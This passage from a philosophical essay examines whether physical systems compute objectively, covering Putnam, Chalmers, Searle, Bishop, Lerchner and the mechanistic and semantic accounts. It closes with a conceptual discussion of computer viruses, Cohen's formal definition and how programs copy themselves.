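[1, 2] = C, [2, 2] = D, [3, 2] = C, [4, 2] = D

The steps are now reliable, and if the dial had been at 2, C would have led to D. As long as the clock keeps running, the object implements the whole table. Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain a clock and a dial, since even marks on a rock could serve as a dial. He therefore accepts a slightly weaker version of Putnam's result for automata without inputs. He concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind because each can only follow a fixed sequence of states, like a wind-up toy.

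Automata with inputs are harder to imitate, but Chalmers found a way. It requires an *input memory*, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a list of them. For each list, one can work out which state the automaton should be in and let f pair the two. An object with an input memory, a dial and the right outputs satisfies the condition for every input, including those it never receives. So a device that always outputs 0 would also implement the prime tester, provided it had a dial and kept a list of the numbers it had been given. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but says "we are stuck with it" for automata of this kind.

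Chalmers's solution is to take account of the parts of a state. A computer's state consists of many bits that affect one another, whereas states A and B have no parts. He therefore defines a *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of values, with a rule for how each value changes. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each value, and the regions must affect one another as the rules prescribe.

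A two-bit counter, for example, runs 00, 01, 10, 11 and then returns to 00. The right-hand bit changes at every step, and the left-hand bit changes only when the right-hand bit is 1. If f only has to match whole states, the rock implements this counter, with s1 as 00, s2 as 01, s3 as 10 and s4 as 11. The left-hand bit is then 1 when the rock is in s3 or s4, and the right-hand bit is 1 when it is in s2 or s4. But these are states of the whole rock, so no region of it holds the left-hand bit, and nobody could change that bit alone. In a chip each bit has its own flip-flop, so an engineer can set either one and check whether the circuit then follows the rules.

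Chalmers admits that this definition still counts some false implementations, though only impossibly large ones. Every part of such a system would have to record the state of every other part at each step. A system with three parts would triple in size each time, so after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times its original size. He thinks a better definition would exclude even these systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of step, but he does not work this out. The definition may also be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a value can move between physical locations while the program runs, so it has no fixed region of its own.

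### Dancing with pixies

In *Dancing with Pixies*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop argues against the view that running a suitable program is enough to produce conscious experience. He defends the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same states as a given program running on a given input. On any particular run, a machine receives one sequence of inputs and uses only part of its table, and Bishop thinks the unused part cannot affect what the machine experiences. If running a suitable program were enough, he says, every rock would have experiences too, and there would be little pixies dancing everywhere.

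One of his examples is a machine that Alan Turing described. A wheel with three positions, q1, q2 and q3, clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights when the wheel stops in one of these positions. The table for the wheel has six entries, one for each position with the brake on and one for each with the brake off. But if the brake stays off, the wheel runs q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3. A car's milometer can match this sequence as it goes from 1 to 6 if we treat 1 and 4 as q1, 2 and 5 as q2, and 3 and 6 as q3.

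Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square, experiences it as bright red and reports its colour. An engineer deletes, one by one, the branches of its program that this input does not use. The robot still behaves exactly as before. In the end it has no branches left and runs through a fixed series of states like clockwork, so a milometer or a rock could match them. If the clockwork robot has no experience of red, the experience must have faded or disappeared along the way, although the engineer deleted only instructions that were not running. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Bishop rejects this as implausible and concludes that the original robot and the clockwork one must have the same experience. He adapted an argument that Chalmers had used to defend the possibility of conscious machines.

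Chalmers objected, by Bishop's account, that the original robot is sensitive to its input and the clockwork one is not. Bishop replied that a fault could also make the original robot insensitive. If its image store jammed with the red square in it, the robot would report red whatever was in front of the camera, yet it would be running the same program on the same numbers. This reply is not very convincing, because the jammed robot still has all its branches. If someone put a green square in the store, it would report green. Chalmers made a similar point in 1996 about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Their brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex, so that stimulation can count as the input. The clockwork robot would not respond to a change in its input, whichever part of it was treated as receiving that input.

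Bishop also says that unused instructions could affect experience only through some non-physical influence. But deleting an instruction changes charges or connections in the machine, so the two robots differ physically. It is harder to say whether a difference in idle parts could affect experience. Chalmers mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin but leaves it for another occasion. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, presents Bishop's case as a dilemma. If computation requires little or no causation, the arguments of Putnam and Searle make it too observer-relative to explain consciousness. According to the talk, a strongly causal notion of computation is much more plausible, and Bishop needs the robot story to argue against it.

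Questions about computation and meaning are easier to answer than questions about experience. Suppose one ticket barrier opens only for valid tickets and another has jammed open. A passenger with a valid ticket can walk through either, but only the working barrier has checked the ticket, because only it would have stopped an invalid one. Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing, put a similar objection to Bishop. He said that a machine does not recognise a string of symbols just by going through a certain sequence of states, because it also matters what it would have done with other strings. Bishop answered that recognising a string and having an experience are different properties, and he left open whether a system that understands a language must be sensitive to other inputs. So even if he is right about experience, his argument does not show that a rock computes or that its states mean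 anything. He still uses the argument against computational accounts of consciousness, most recently in *From Maps to Metabolism*, which he wrote with Slawomir Nasuto.

### When the mapping does the work

To write down f for the rock, someone must first know which states the program goes through, and this usually means running the program on something else. Bishop attributes this objection to Douglas Hofstadter, who thought that a mapping made up afterwards was not science. Bishop replies that once someone has the mapping, they can use it to read off the states on a second run with the same input. He sees no real difference between this and letting 5 volts stand for "true". His reply works for a milometer, which someone can wind back to the start. But Putnam's proof assumes that the rock is never in the same state twice, so f would not cover its states on a second run.

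The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. He considers using a waterfall to play chess. The player would have to encode the position as a state of the water, wait for the water to fall, and decode a move from the result. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consulted the waterfall, another program could play equally well without it, using about as much time and memory. In effect, the encoding and decoding would compute the move. Similarly, someone who maps s4 to "56" and claims that the rock has multiplied 7 by 8 had to know the answer already to choose the label.

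For TTL gates, f is a short rule about voltages that stays the same length as the program runs, but for the rock, f needs a new entry at every step.

Some critics reply that Aaronson has shown only that a waterfall is useless to chess players, and that it might still compute something when nobody is there to decode it. They have a point, since his conjecture is unproven and concerns systems that can answer many different questions, whereas Bishop's claim is about a single run. But whether a short mapping exists does not depend on what anyone finds useful. Some forms of encryption let a computer work on data without decrypting it. If the owner destroys the only key, the results become useless, and perhaps nobody will ever discover what the computer is working out. Decryption with the lost key is still a short mapping from the computer's states to those of the original program. There is almost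 certainly no such mapping from a rock's states to those of a long program.

### Would motion depend on an observer too?

The philosopher James Blackmon gave Searle a different answer in 2013. He was willing to suppose that the wall matches WordStar under some description, even in what it would have done in other circumstances, but he denied that this makes computation observer-relative. A parked car is at rest relative to the road and moves at about 30 kilometres a second relative to the Sun. For any speed below that of light, there is a frame of reference in which the car has that speed. Blackmon argued that Searle's reasoning would therefore make motion observer-relative too. It would also make meaning observer-relative, because any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. He thought nobody would accept these consequences.

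In Blackmon's view, a system runs a program only relative to a mapping, just as an object has a certain speed only relative to a frame of reference. People seldom mention the frame when they talk about speed, or the mapping when they talk about software. But a car would have the same speed relative to the Sun even if nobody had ever measured it, and a computation can likewise be relative to a mapping without depending on an observer.

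Blackmon also argued that Searle's account implies that nothing computes, not even a personal computer. The rock shows the problem with leaving out the mapping. The automaton with the table A → B, B → A fits the rock just as well if s1 and s3 are B and s2 and s4 are A. If we ignore the difference between the two mappings, the rock is in both A and B at 12:00, but an automaton can be in only one state at a time. The same problem arises for a computer's voltages.

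The comparison with motion is more damaging to Searle than the comparison with meaning, because many philosophers already think that words get their meaning from people. But even these philosophers do not say that "gift" means everything it could mean in some possible language. Blackmon's reply also still allows that the wall runs WordStar relative to some mapping, so we still have to restrict the mappings to explain why a wall cannot replace a computer.

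If any mapping is allowed, every object runs every program, and saying that a machine runs WordStar gives no information about the machine. Under Chalmers's conditions, saying that an object runs WordStar is almost certainly false of Searle's wall and can be true of a personal computer, and one has to examine the object to find out. The conditions may still allow several mappings for the same machine. Chalmers accepts this and sees no threat in it, because whether each mapping satisfies the conditions is still an objective question. But Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the claim that running the right computation is enough for a mind.

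## Is there one right answer to what a chip computes?

If several mappings for the same chip satisfy Chalmers's conditions, it isn't obvious which of them, if any, describes the computation the chip really performs. Searle thought physics could never settle this, however strict the definition, because a physical state is a symbol only if someone treats it as one. Preston calls this Searle's "observer-relativity" argument and discusses it separately from the argument about the wall.

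### Symbols and physical properties

The argument has four steps:

1. Alan Turing described computing as changing symbols by rules, for example rewriting a 0 on a tape as a 1.
2. "Symbol" is not the name of a physical property, as "mass" is. Voltages, cogs and water in pipes can all serve as 0s and 1s, and what they have in common is only that someone can treat them that way.
3. A physical state is therefore a symbol only relative to someone who treats it or uses it as one.
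4. Since computing consists of handling symbols, people assign computations to physical systems and do not discover them there.

As Searle put it, "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". In his earlier and better-known Chinese Room argument, he held that syntax is not enough for semantics but assumed that a computer at least has a syntax, an assumption he called a mistake in 1990.

Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so although manufacturers can make one from brass or steel, nobody claims they could make one from pigeons. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn did claim that trained pigeons could carry out a computation. Searle concludes that a computer's physics matters only because it has to allow people to assign 0s and 1s.

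He accepts that there are patterns in nature. Researchers might find a series of events in his brain that matches the running of a text editor, just as explorers might find a rock in the shape of a chair. But the rock functions as a chair only for people who use it or think of it as one, and he says the same of the events in his brain.

Some philosophers hope to avoid this by breaking a computation into simpler steps. To multiply six by eight, a machine adds sixes. It adds by operating on binary digits, using switches so simple that they need no intelligence. Searle replies that someone still has to count the positions of a switch as 0 and 1. A computer's user can do this, but a brain has no user inside it. He also thinks that anyone who accepts that the multiplication exists only in an observer's interpretation must accept the same about the 0s and 1s.

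Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle gives "intrinsic" several meanings. To say that syntax is intrinsic to physics may mean that the physical facts determine a system's syntax, that syntax can be defined in physical terms, or that syntax is real and not something observers read in. The first and third can be true when the second is false. No physicist could define "traffic jam" in terms of mass and charge, since ships and ants can form jams as well as cars. Yet the positions and speeds of the cars determine whether there is a jam on a road, and the drivers are stuck whether or not anyone calls it a jam. Step 2 shows at most that "symbol" has no definition in physical terms. To get to step 3, Searle also has to show that the physical facts do not determine which states are symbols.

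Endicott also denies that people who think the mind is a computer regard the multiplying as less real than the switches. On the usual view, he says, the higher levels are just as real and *supervene* on the lower ones, which means two machines cannot differ at the higher level without differing at the lower one. He concludes that Searle's main premises "need further support".

### One gate, two truth tables

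A single logic gate provides some of that support. Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and outputs 0 volts otherwise. The last two columns of the table show two ways to translate its behaviour into 0s and 1s.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | 5 V is 1, 0 V is 0 | 5 V is 0, 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
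| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The logical function AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, as in the fourth column. OR gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, as in the fifth. So the gate computes AND if high counts as 1, and OR if high counts as 0. Texas Instruments specified the convention when it sold its 7408 chip as a set of "positive-AND" gates, where "positive" means that high counts as 1.

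The stricter conditions that excluded the rock do not rule out either translation. Both are short, stay fixed, and give the right answer for inputs that the gate never receives.

Relabelling cannot make this gate compute every function, however. The gate's output is high in one row out of four. If we swap the labels on the output, it gives 1 in three rows, and swapping the labels on an input only changes the order of the rows. Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, which happens in two rows, so no relabelling can produce it. Of the 16 possible truth tables for two inputs and one output, this gate can give only eight, even if we choose the labels separately for each of the three wires.

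Some circuits compute the same function whether high voltage counts as 1 or 0. One example is the full adder, the standard building block for binary addition. It has three input wires and two output wires, which give the number of 1s among the inputs as a two-digit binary number. Suppose one input is high and two are low. If high counts as 1, the total is 1, or 01 in binary, so the left output wire is low and the right one is high. If high counts as 0, the inputs contain two 1s, and the same output voltages represent 10, which is binary for 2. The total is also correct under both readings for every other combination of inputs.

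In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto use the AND/OR gate to argue that what a device computes always depends on an observer's mapping. They concede in a footnote that fewer functions fit a system as it becomes more complex, but add that its function still depends on the threshold someone chooses between the two logical values. This moves the dispute from whether people label high voltages 1 or 0 to why a whole range of voltages counts as one value.

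### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner's March 2026 argument is about these ranges. Google DeepMind lists the paper among its publications, but Lerchner states that the research and conclusions are his own and do not necessarily reflect his employer's views.

Lerchner separates two things that he thinks people confuse. *Discretisation* is a physical process in which a circuit settles into a stable state, such as a transistor holding at 5 volts, and this suppresses noise. *Alphabetisation* assigns such states to a finite set of symbols chosen beforehand, such as 0 and 1. He argues that physics can produce stable states but not an alphabet, because someone, his mapmaker, has to decide that countless slightly different voltages are all the same symbol.

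He bases his claim that the mapmaker must have experiences on his theory of concepts. To form the concept "red", he says, an agent has to see several red things and pick out what they have in common. A program that sorts colours into clusters finds only a dense region in a set of numbers. He concludes that no computation could produce consciousness, because consciousness must come before concepts, and concepts before computation.

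He thinks using analog hardware would not change this. The gears of an analog clock move according to the laws of mechanics, and the clock tells the time only because someone has paired the angles of its hands with times of day.

Lerchner's main example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. Depending on how someone maps the voltages to meanings, the sequence can be read as a melody, the same melody played backwards or a stream of market prices. It can also be read as noise if someone divides the voltages more coarsely or finely. Lerchner says that nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings.

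Reading the voltages as market prices is easy, since one can pair each voltage with a price. Reading them as the backward melody is usually much harder. Suppose the voltages are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the first key reads them as the notes C, C, D, E. Played backwards, the tune is E, D, C, C. A key that produced this tune would have to read 1 volt as E the first time and as D the second, so it would have to depend on the time as well as the voltage, as Putnam's mapping for the rock did. A key that depends only on the voltage can change which notes we hear, but it must give the same note for the first two voltages because they are equal.

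### What does the grouping?

The *mechanistic account* of computation explains the ranges differently. It holds that a system computes when it has the function of processing physical states by a rule, whatever those states represent. Piccinini, its best-known defender, calls the states *digits*. Two voltages are digits of the same type if they have the same effect on a given type of processor.

Lerchner says that the change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts in his example makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has declared the two voltages identical. But both are in the high range of the TTL inverters described earlier, so an inverter that receives either one outputs a low voltage, whatever anyone has declared.

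We choose which voltages to call "zero" and which to call "one", but which voltages can be grouped together depends on the inverter. If a technician swapped the two words in every manual for a machine, no voltage in the machine would change. But if the technician replaced the second inverter with one that switches at 2.05 volts, an input of 2.0 volts would now give a high output and an input of 2.1 volts a low one, and the difference might spread through the rest of the machine. An engineer who still grouped the two voltages together would make wrong predictions about the machine.

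People designed the inverter to group voltages as it does, but it does not need anyone to go on making that choice. Similarly, a sieve maker decides how wide the holes should be, but whether a stone then falls through depends on the stone and the sieve. The inverter's grouping also does not exactly match the published specification. Each actual inverter switches somewhere in the forbidden band, typically near 1.4 volts, and anyone can measure where with a meter.

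Lerchner also concludes from his example that the causal dynamics of a computation do not supervene on the physics of the machine, but this does not follow. In his example, the voltage differs while the symbol stays the same, which supervenience allows. To show that supervenience fails, he would need two physically identical machines, in identical surroundings, that compute different things. The AND/OR gate is closer to such a case, but only the labels given to its voltages change.

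Lerchner could reply that he already accepts discretisation, but that a stable voltage is not a symbol until it means something to somebody. If symbols must mean something to somebody, he is right that an inverter doesn't handle symbols. But then he and Piccinini are using "computation" for different things, and Piccinini's claim about the inverter could still be true. Lerchner also writes that an organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without anyone inside the organism making a choice. If metabolism can do this without an interpreter, he needs to explain why the physics of a circuit can't. His answer is that the organism has experiences and the circuit does not, so his argument depends more on a claim about experience than on one about voltages.

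In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst applies the mechanistic account to the AND/OR gate. He accepts that the gate computes neither AND nor OR until someone attaches labels, but he thinks the voltages and how the gate processes them are enough to identify what it computes. In his view, a voltage is an instance of a digit, not a representation of one. He considers "AND" and "OR" convenient descriptions at a more abstract level, which the computation does not depend on.

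The philosopher Mark Sprevak has pointed out a drawback of this view. Two computers could be alike inside, yet one processes chess moves while the other predicts the stock market. Many people would say that they compute the same function in one sense and different functions in another. Dewhurst can accept only that they compute the same function. He thinks that what we use the machines for is irrelevant to what they compute, and that our intuitions about this are unreliable.

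It is also unclear how similar two devices must be to perform the same computation. Suppose a second gate outputs 0 volts only when both of its inputs are at 0 volts. It has the same structure as the gate in the table, with the two voltages exchanged. But replacing one gate with the other in a working circuit would usually make the circuit fail. If the particular voltages matter, the two gates compute different things, and no electrical device computes the same thing as a hydraulic one. Nir Fresco and Marcin Miłkowski think this consequence is unacceptable and argue that the mechanistic account does not imply it. Fresco has also argued, with Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf, that a system's physical behaviour usually does not determine which mathematical function it computes.

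### Should content decide?

According to *semantic accounts*, a process is a computation only if its states represent something. Sprevak defends this and calls it the received view. One of his arguments compares a machine that takes electrical signals with one that takes marbles. If both do the same sum, their common feature seems to be that the signals and the marbles stand for the same numbers. Dewhurst replies that they perform the same computation only if the digits and processors inside them are organised similarly.

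Shagrir also defends a semantic account. He thinks a physical system may implement several computations at once, and that the content of its states determines which one matters. His example is a device that distinguishes three voltage ranges (low, middle and high). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

Suppose high counts as 1, and middle and low both count as 0. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes AND. If middle counts as 1 instead, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device computes OR. The labels haven't been swapped, since high is 1 and low is 0 both times. But the grouping has changed, even though on the mechanistic account it was supposed to depend on the device.

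Someone who accepts the mechanistic account can answer that the device has three digits, because it responds differently to all three ranges. Its full table has nine rows, and AND and OR each leave out some of this detail. If the next component in the circuit responds only to a high voltage, middle and low voltages have the same effect on it, and the device works as an AND gate in that circuit. Piccinini gives an answer of this kind, based on how a device interacts with the things around it rather than on what its states represent.

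His answer works less well if the next component also responds to all three ranges. Nothing in the circuit then favours either grouping, and Shagrir can say that content determines which function the device computes. For example, if the device is part of a burglar alarm, and a high voltage stands for an intruder while the other two stand for no intruder, it computes AND. A defender of the mechanistic account could insist that the device just computes the function with nine rows. That describes the device correctly, but it doesn't explain why an engineer would say the alarm checks whether both sensors have detected an intruder.

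Dewhurst's main objection is that semantic accounts make computation depend on an observer. He adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters. Panamanian quarter-balboas have the same size, shape and weight, so the machine accepts them too, and either coin puts it in the same internal state. Whether that state represents a quarter or a quarter-balboa depends on factors such as which country the machine is in. Dewhurst concludes that what the state represents is relative to an external observer.

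The example shows only that content depends on something outside the machine. As with water and twater, that can be the system's surroundings rather than an interpreter. So whether a semantic account makes computation observer-relative depends on where content comes from. If a laptop's states get their content only from people, then what the laptop computes also depends on people. If brain states have original content, a brain could compute without anyone interpreting it. A defender of a semantic account could therefore agree with Searle about laptops and disagree with him about brains.

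### Three tiers of choice

Ma and Kanai's *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) is the most detailed reply to Lerchner. It is about consciousness, but most of it applies to computation in general. Ma and Kanai argue that critics of computation confuse interpreting a state with identifying it by its effects. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate or changes what a memory cell stores is a fact about the circuit. They distinguish three tiers of choice in describing what a system computes. The third column gives examples of these tiers for logic gates.

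| Tier | What someone chooses | Example | Could a measurement show that the choice is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Labels | Names for the states | Calling 5 volts "1" or "0" | No |
| (ii) Partition | The boundary of the system, its variables and the changes to try out on them | One gate or a whole adder; voltage or temperature | Yes |
| (iii) Grain | How finely to divide the states | Two ranges of voltage or two hundred | Yes, once the partition is fixed |

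At the third tier, researchers can use a measure to choose the grain. One candidate is *effective information*, the mutual information between a state that an experimenter sets at random and the state that follows. If an experimenter sets an inverter's input to low or high with equal probability, the output gives 1 bit of information about the input. Splitting the high range into 2.0 to 3.5 volts and 3.5 to 5 volts adds almost no information, because both halves lead to nearly the same output.

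Ma and Kanai also set two criteria for any computational property that might matter to consciousness:

- C1 requires the property to stay the same when someone renames a system's variables without changing how they affect one another. A triangle remains a triangle if we swap the x-axis and the y-axis. By contrast, which side of a coin counts as "heads" in a bet depends entirely on what people have agreed.
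- C2 requires the system to have several variables that constrain one another, and requires this organisation to show up when someone changes one of them. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms passes C1 but fails C2, because in a simple description it has only one variable. A recording of a machine's states also fails, since changing one of the recorded states does not have the effects that it would have had in the machine.

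Computing AND rather than OR fails C1, because renaming the voltages turns one into the other. The static memory cell described earlier passes both criteria. Its two inverters hold each other in place whichever voltage we call 1, and forcing one to change makes the other change too. Ma and Kanai say explicitly that the criteria are not sufficient for consciousness, so passing them does not make a memory cell conscious.

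The two researchers expect Lerchner to object that choosing which changes to try on a system also chooses an alphabet. They answer that only one of these choices can be mistaken. Calling 5 volts "0" just changes its name, but someone who puts 2.0 and 2.1 volts in different groups predicts that they will affect the next inverter differently, and a meter will show that they don't.

They concede that the system's own behaviour determines the grain only after researchers have chosen a partition and a measure for selecting the grain. Different measures may select different grains in the same system. They say that evidence constrains these choices, but they don't claim that the system determines them.

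### Bishop and Nasuto's rejoinder

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto argue that the mechanistic account still needs a mapmaker. They say that if two different machines perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical with either machine. It has to be an abstract type that includes both, and someone must decide which systems belong to it. Requiring a certain kind of mechanism narrows the type but leaves it just as abstract.

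This argument would apply to far more than computation. Pumping is also an abstract type that covers both hearts and bicycle pumps, and people decided what the word "pump" should cover. Yet Searle uses the heart's pumping as an example of something intrinsic, which does not depend on how we describe it. If hearts can pump without a mapmaker, then being an abstract type does not show that computation needs one.

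Bishop and Nasuto's other argument concerns Miłkowski's view that natural selection can give a mechanism a function without any designer or interpreter. They accept that this narrows down the possible descriptions and rules out the claim that rocks run every program. But they think that although evolution favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, it does not settle which of a mechanism's states count as inputs or outputs, or which physical changes count as steps in a computation. They conclude that the same evolved mechanism will support several incompatible computational descriptions, and they cite the AND/OR gate as evidence.

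Bishop and Nasuto are right that someone has to choose a boundary. Suppose an inverter follows the gate in the table, and high counts as 1. The system computes AND if we draw the boundary in front of the inverter, and NAND (AND with the output reversed) if we include it. These descriptions are compatible because they cover different stretches of the same circuit. The length of a journey also depends on where we start measuring, but a road has a length whether or not anyone drives along it. AND and OR are also compatible once each description states which voltage counts as 1. The three-range device is better evidence for Bishop and Nasuto, because there the two descriptions group the voltages differently. Even so, both simplify the same nine-row table, which does not depend on who is looking.

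Bishop and Nasuto also discuss a chess program used to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. They say there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from the human practices around it. This is plausible as a claim about whether the program is playing chess. It doesn't follow that these practices determine which voltages switch which transistors, or how the program would have responded to another input.

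For any given part of a chip, there is a right answer to how it groups voltages and what each group does. But whether a gate computes AND or OR often depends on which voltage someone calls 1. Searle's argument is sound for the names of the symbols, but the mechanistic account does not depend on those names.

This also affects his original question of whether the brain is a digital computer. He thought no fact about the brain could settle it. On the mechanistic account, physiologists can settle it by finding out whether neurons process strings of digits. The evidence about graded potentials and the timing of spikes suggests they don't. If that is right, the brain isn't a digital computer, for physiological reasons that don't depend on observers.

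## Does a computer virus need a mind to interpret it, or only a machine to run it?

On a disk, a computer virus is a pattern of magnetised spots or trapped charges. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, gives its typical length as 200 to 4,000 bytes, which is at most a page or two of text. A virus that nothing runs stays where it is. One can therefore argue that without an interpreter the disk holds only a pattern, with no instructions and so no virus.

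The American computer scientist Fred Cohen, who first defined computer viruses formally, seems to agree. He wrote in *Computer Viruses* (1987) that there is no fundamental distinction between information that can serve as data and information that can serve as a program, and that, in effect, "information only has meaning in its interpretation". But his example of an interpreter is a program that executes text someone has typed, which it can do without understanding the text.

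Cohen also describes a computer that can only display files. A programmer could open a virus on this machine, read it and understand what it would do on another computer. The virus would still not spread, because the machine has no way to change a file. On an ordinary computer, a virus can spread without anyone understanding it.

Whether a file can spread a virus depends on whether the machine executes any of its contents, not on its type. Spafford says that pure data cannot spread a virus because nothing executes it. A letter in a text file is normally safe for this reason. But some editors execute certain sequences of characters as commands when they open a file, so a text file can spread a virus if it is opened in one of them.

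Some things spread only if someone understands them. Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, ask whether chain letters and email scares count as viruses. A false warning about a virus spreads because people read it, believe it and forward it. If it reaches an office where nobody knows the language, it probably goes no further. A virus that spreads by running can do so even if its code contains no words that anyone can read.

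### Cohen's definition

Cohen used Turing machines to define computer viruses formally in *Computational Aspects of Computer Viruses* (1989). A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

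Let M be a machine of this kind and V a set of finite sequences of symbols. V is a *viral set* for M if the following holds for every sequence v in V:

Whenever M is in its starting state and reaches the first symbol of v, it later writes at least part of a sequence v′ from V, and the whole of v′ then appears on tape squares that don't overlap with v.

The new sequence v′ may be an exact copy of v or a different member of the set, so the definition includes viruses that change as they spread. It counts a sequence as a virus only relative to some machine, and it does not mention a person who reads the tape.

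Whether a sequence is a virus depends on M, as three simple machines show. The first writes a 1 on the square where it starts and then stops. It has no viruses, because it never writes anywhere else. The second keeps moving to the right and writes a 1 on every square. Every sequence is a virus for this machine, because whatever sequence it starts on, it later writes a 1 beyond the end, and a single 1 is one of the sequences in the set. The third machine checks whether it has started on the sequence 0110 and, if so, writes 0110 again further along. We could build a machine like this for any other finite sequence.

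Cohen proved the general results that these machines illustrate. According to the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, Cohen's 1989 paper shows that there are machines for which every sequence is a virus, that there are machines for which no sequence is, and that any finite sequence is a virus for some machine.

The last result differs from Putnam's claim that every object runs every program, because Putnam left the rock as it was and changed the mapping, whereas Cohen needs a machine with a suitable table. Once we have chosen the machine, we cannot make a sequence viral by relabelling it. Suppose we swap the names of 0 and 1 throughout the third machine's table and on its tape. The sequence is now called 1001, and it still produces another 1001. By contrast, computing AND turned into computing OR when we swapped the names of the voltages.

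Cohen's definition has serious weaknesses as an account of real viruses. Van Zelst (2008), in *Modeling Computer Viruses*, objects that it can count a sequence of a hundred symbols as a virus because the sequence "evolves" into a single symbol, as happens with the second machine above. He also points out that a Turing machine has at most one program on its tape, so a virus would have no other program to infect. Thimbleby and colleagues make the same objection. Spafford notes that the definition would classify compilers and text editors as viruses. Van Zelst concludes that Cohen's results have no bearing on computer viruses.

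His criticism is a good reason not to rely on the theorems, but real processors provide plenty of evidence that whether a program spreads depends on the machine.

### One byte on three processors

Programmers often write a byte as two hexadecimal (base-16) digits. Hexadecimal 76 is 7 × 16 + 6 = 118, or 01110110 in binary. This byte is harmless and occurs in all sorts of files.

| What receives the byte 76 | What happens |
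|---|---|
| Zilog Z80 processor | It stops and waits for a signal from outside |
| MOS 6502 processor | It shifts the bits of a byte in memory one place to the right, using the next byte to find it |
| Intel x86 processor | It jumps to a nearby instruction if the last comparison came out "below or equal" |
| Text editor | It shows the letter v |

Differences like these can stop a virus from spreading. The Elk Cloner virus, which Spafford dates to 1981, spread on the Apple II, a home computer with a 6502 processor. If someone had loaded the virus's bytes into a computer with a Z80 processor, it would have carried out some operations, but almost certainly wouldn't have copied anything. Whether source code acts as a virus also depends on the rules of the programming language. Spinellis published two small self-copying programs and pointed out that one is viral only in Haskell and the other only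 in C.

Engineers decided what most bytes would make a chip do, so someone who thinks instructions depend on minds can reply that the chip carries out the engineers' interpretation, even in their absence. But the designers of the 6502 chip assigned instructions to only 151 of the 256 possible bytes. The chip responded to the other 105 before anyone had interpreted them as instructions, because its circuits respond in some way to every pattern. Some of these bytes combine the effects of two ordinary instructions, and others lock up the chip until someone resets it. Programmers discovered this by experiment, and some of them used the unofficial instructions in games.

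A machine can also run a file even if the artist, the user and the chip's designers all agree that it is a picture. Thimbleby and colleagues describe an error in which a program finishes a task and returns to the wrong address. If that address is inside an image, the processor executes the image data as instructions.

Large files contain many different possible instructions. Spinellis remarks that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music is likely to contain any given pattern of four bytes. Four bytes can form 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, patterns, and the disk has about 18 billion places where one could begin. If the bytes were random, each pattern would appear about four times on average. If an anti-virus program uses one of these patterns to recognise a virus, it will raise a false alarm, although a music player turns the same bytes into a fraction of a second of sound.

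### How a program can copy itself

A program may seem to need a mind, or something like one, to copy itself. Self-copying also raises a logical puzzle, because if the program contains a complete description of itself, that description must include a description of the description, and so on without end.

The mathematician John von Neumann solved this puzzle in the late 1940s, before anyone had written a computer virus. He imagined a machine with one part that can build anything from a description and another that can copy a description without following it. The machine first follows its own description to build a second machine, then gives the new machine a copy of the description. Because the machine both follows and copies the description, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself.

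The same trick works with a card in English:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Someone who follows the instruction on the card will produce another card with the same words. The instruction is the first half of the card, and the half in quotation marks is only text to copy. Someone who knows no English could copy it just as well.

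Most real viruses have an easier task, because they can copy their own bytes from a file or from memory. Thimbleby and colleagues remark that this would be cheating if the aim were to solve the puzzle. But the processor still uses the bytes in two ways. It executes them, and as it does so it copies them to another place as if they were ordinary numbers. A Z80 stops when it executes the byte 76 but carries on when it copies that byte from one address to another. Whether the byte is program or data here depends on what the chip does with it, and nobody has to reinterpret it.

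The computer scientist Jean-Yves Marion describes self-copying as the solution to an equation. Suppose a specification S says what to do with some piece of code v, for example "add v to the end of every document". A virus is then a program that satisfies

v = S(v)

Here the equals sign means that running v has the same effect as carrying out the specification on v's own code. Mathematicians call such a solution a *fixed point*. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that every specification a program could carry out has a fixed point.

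Marion's specification is self-referential, since it mentions the program it defines, but this doesn't show that the virus is about itself. The equation only requires the code that runs to match the code it writes. Two prints from the same photographic negative also match without either being about the other.

### What the host contributes

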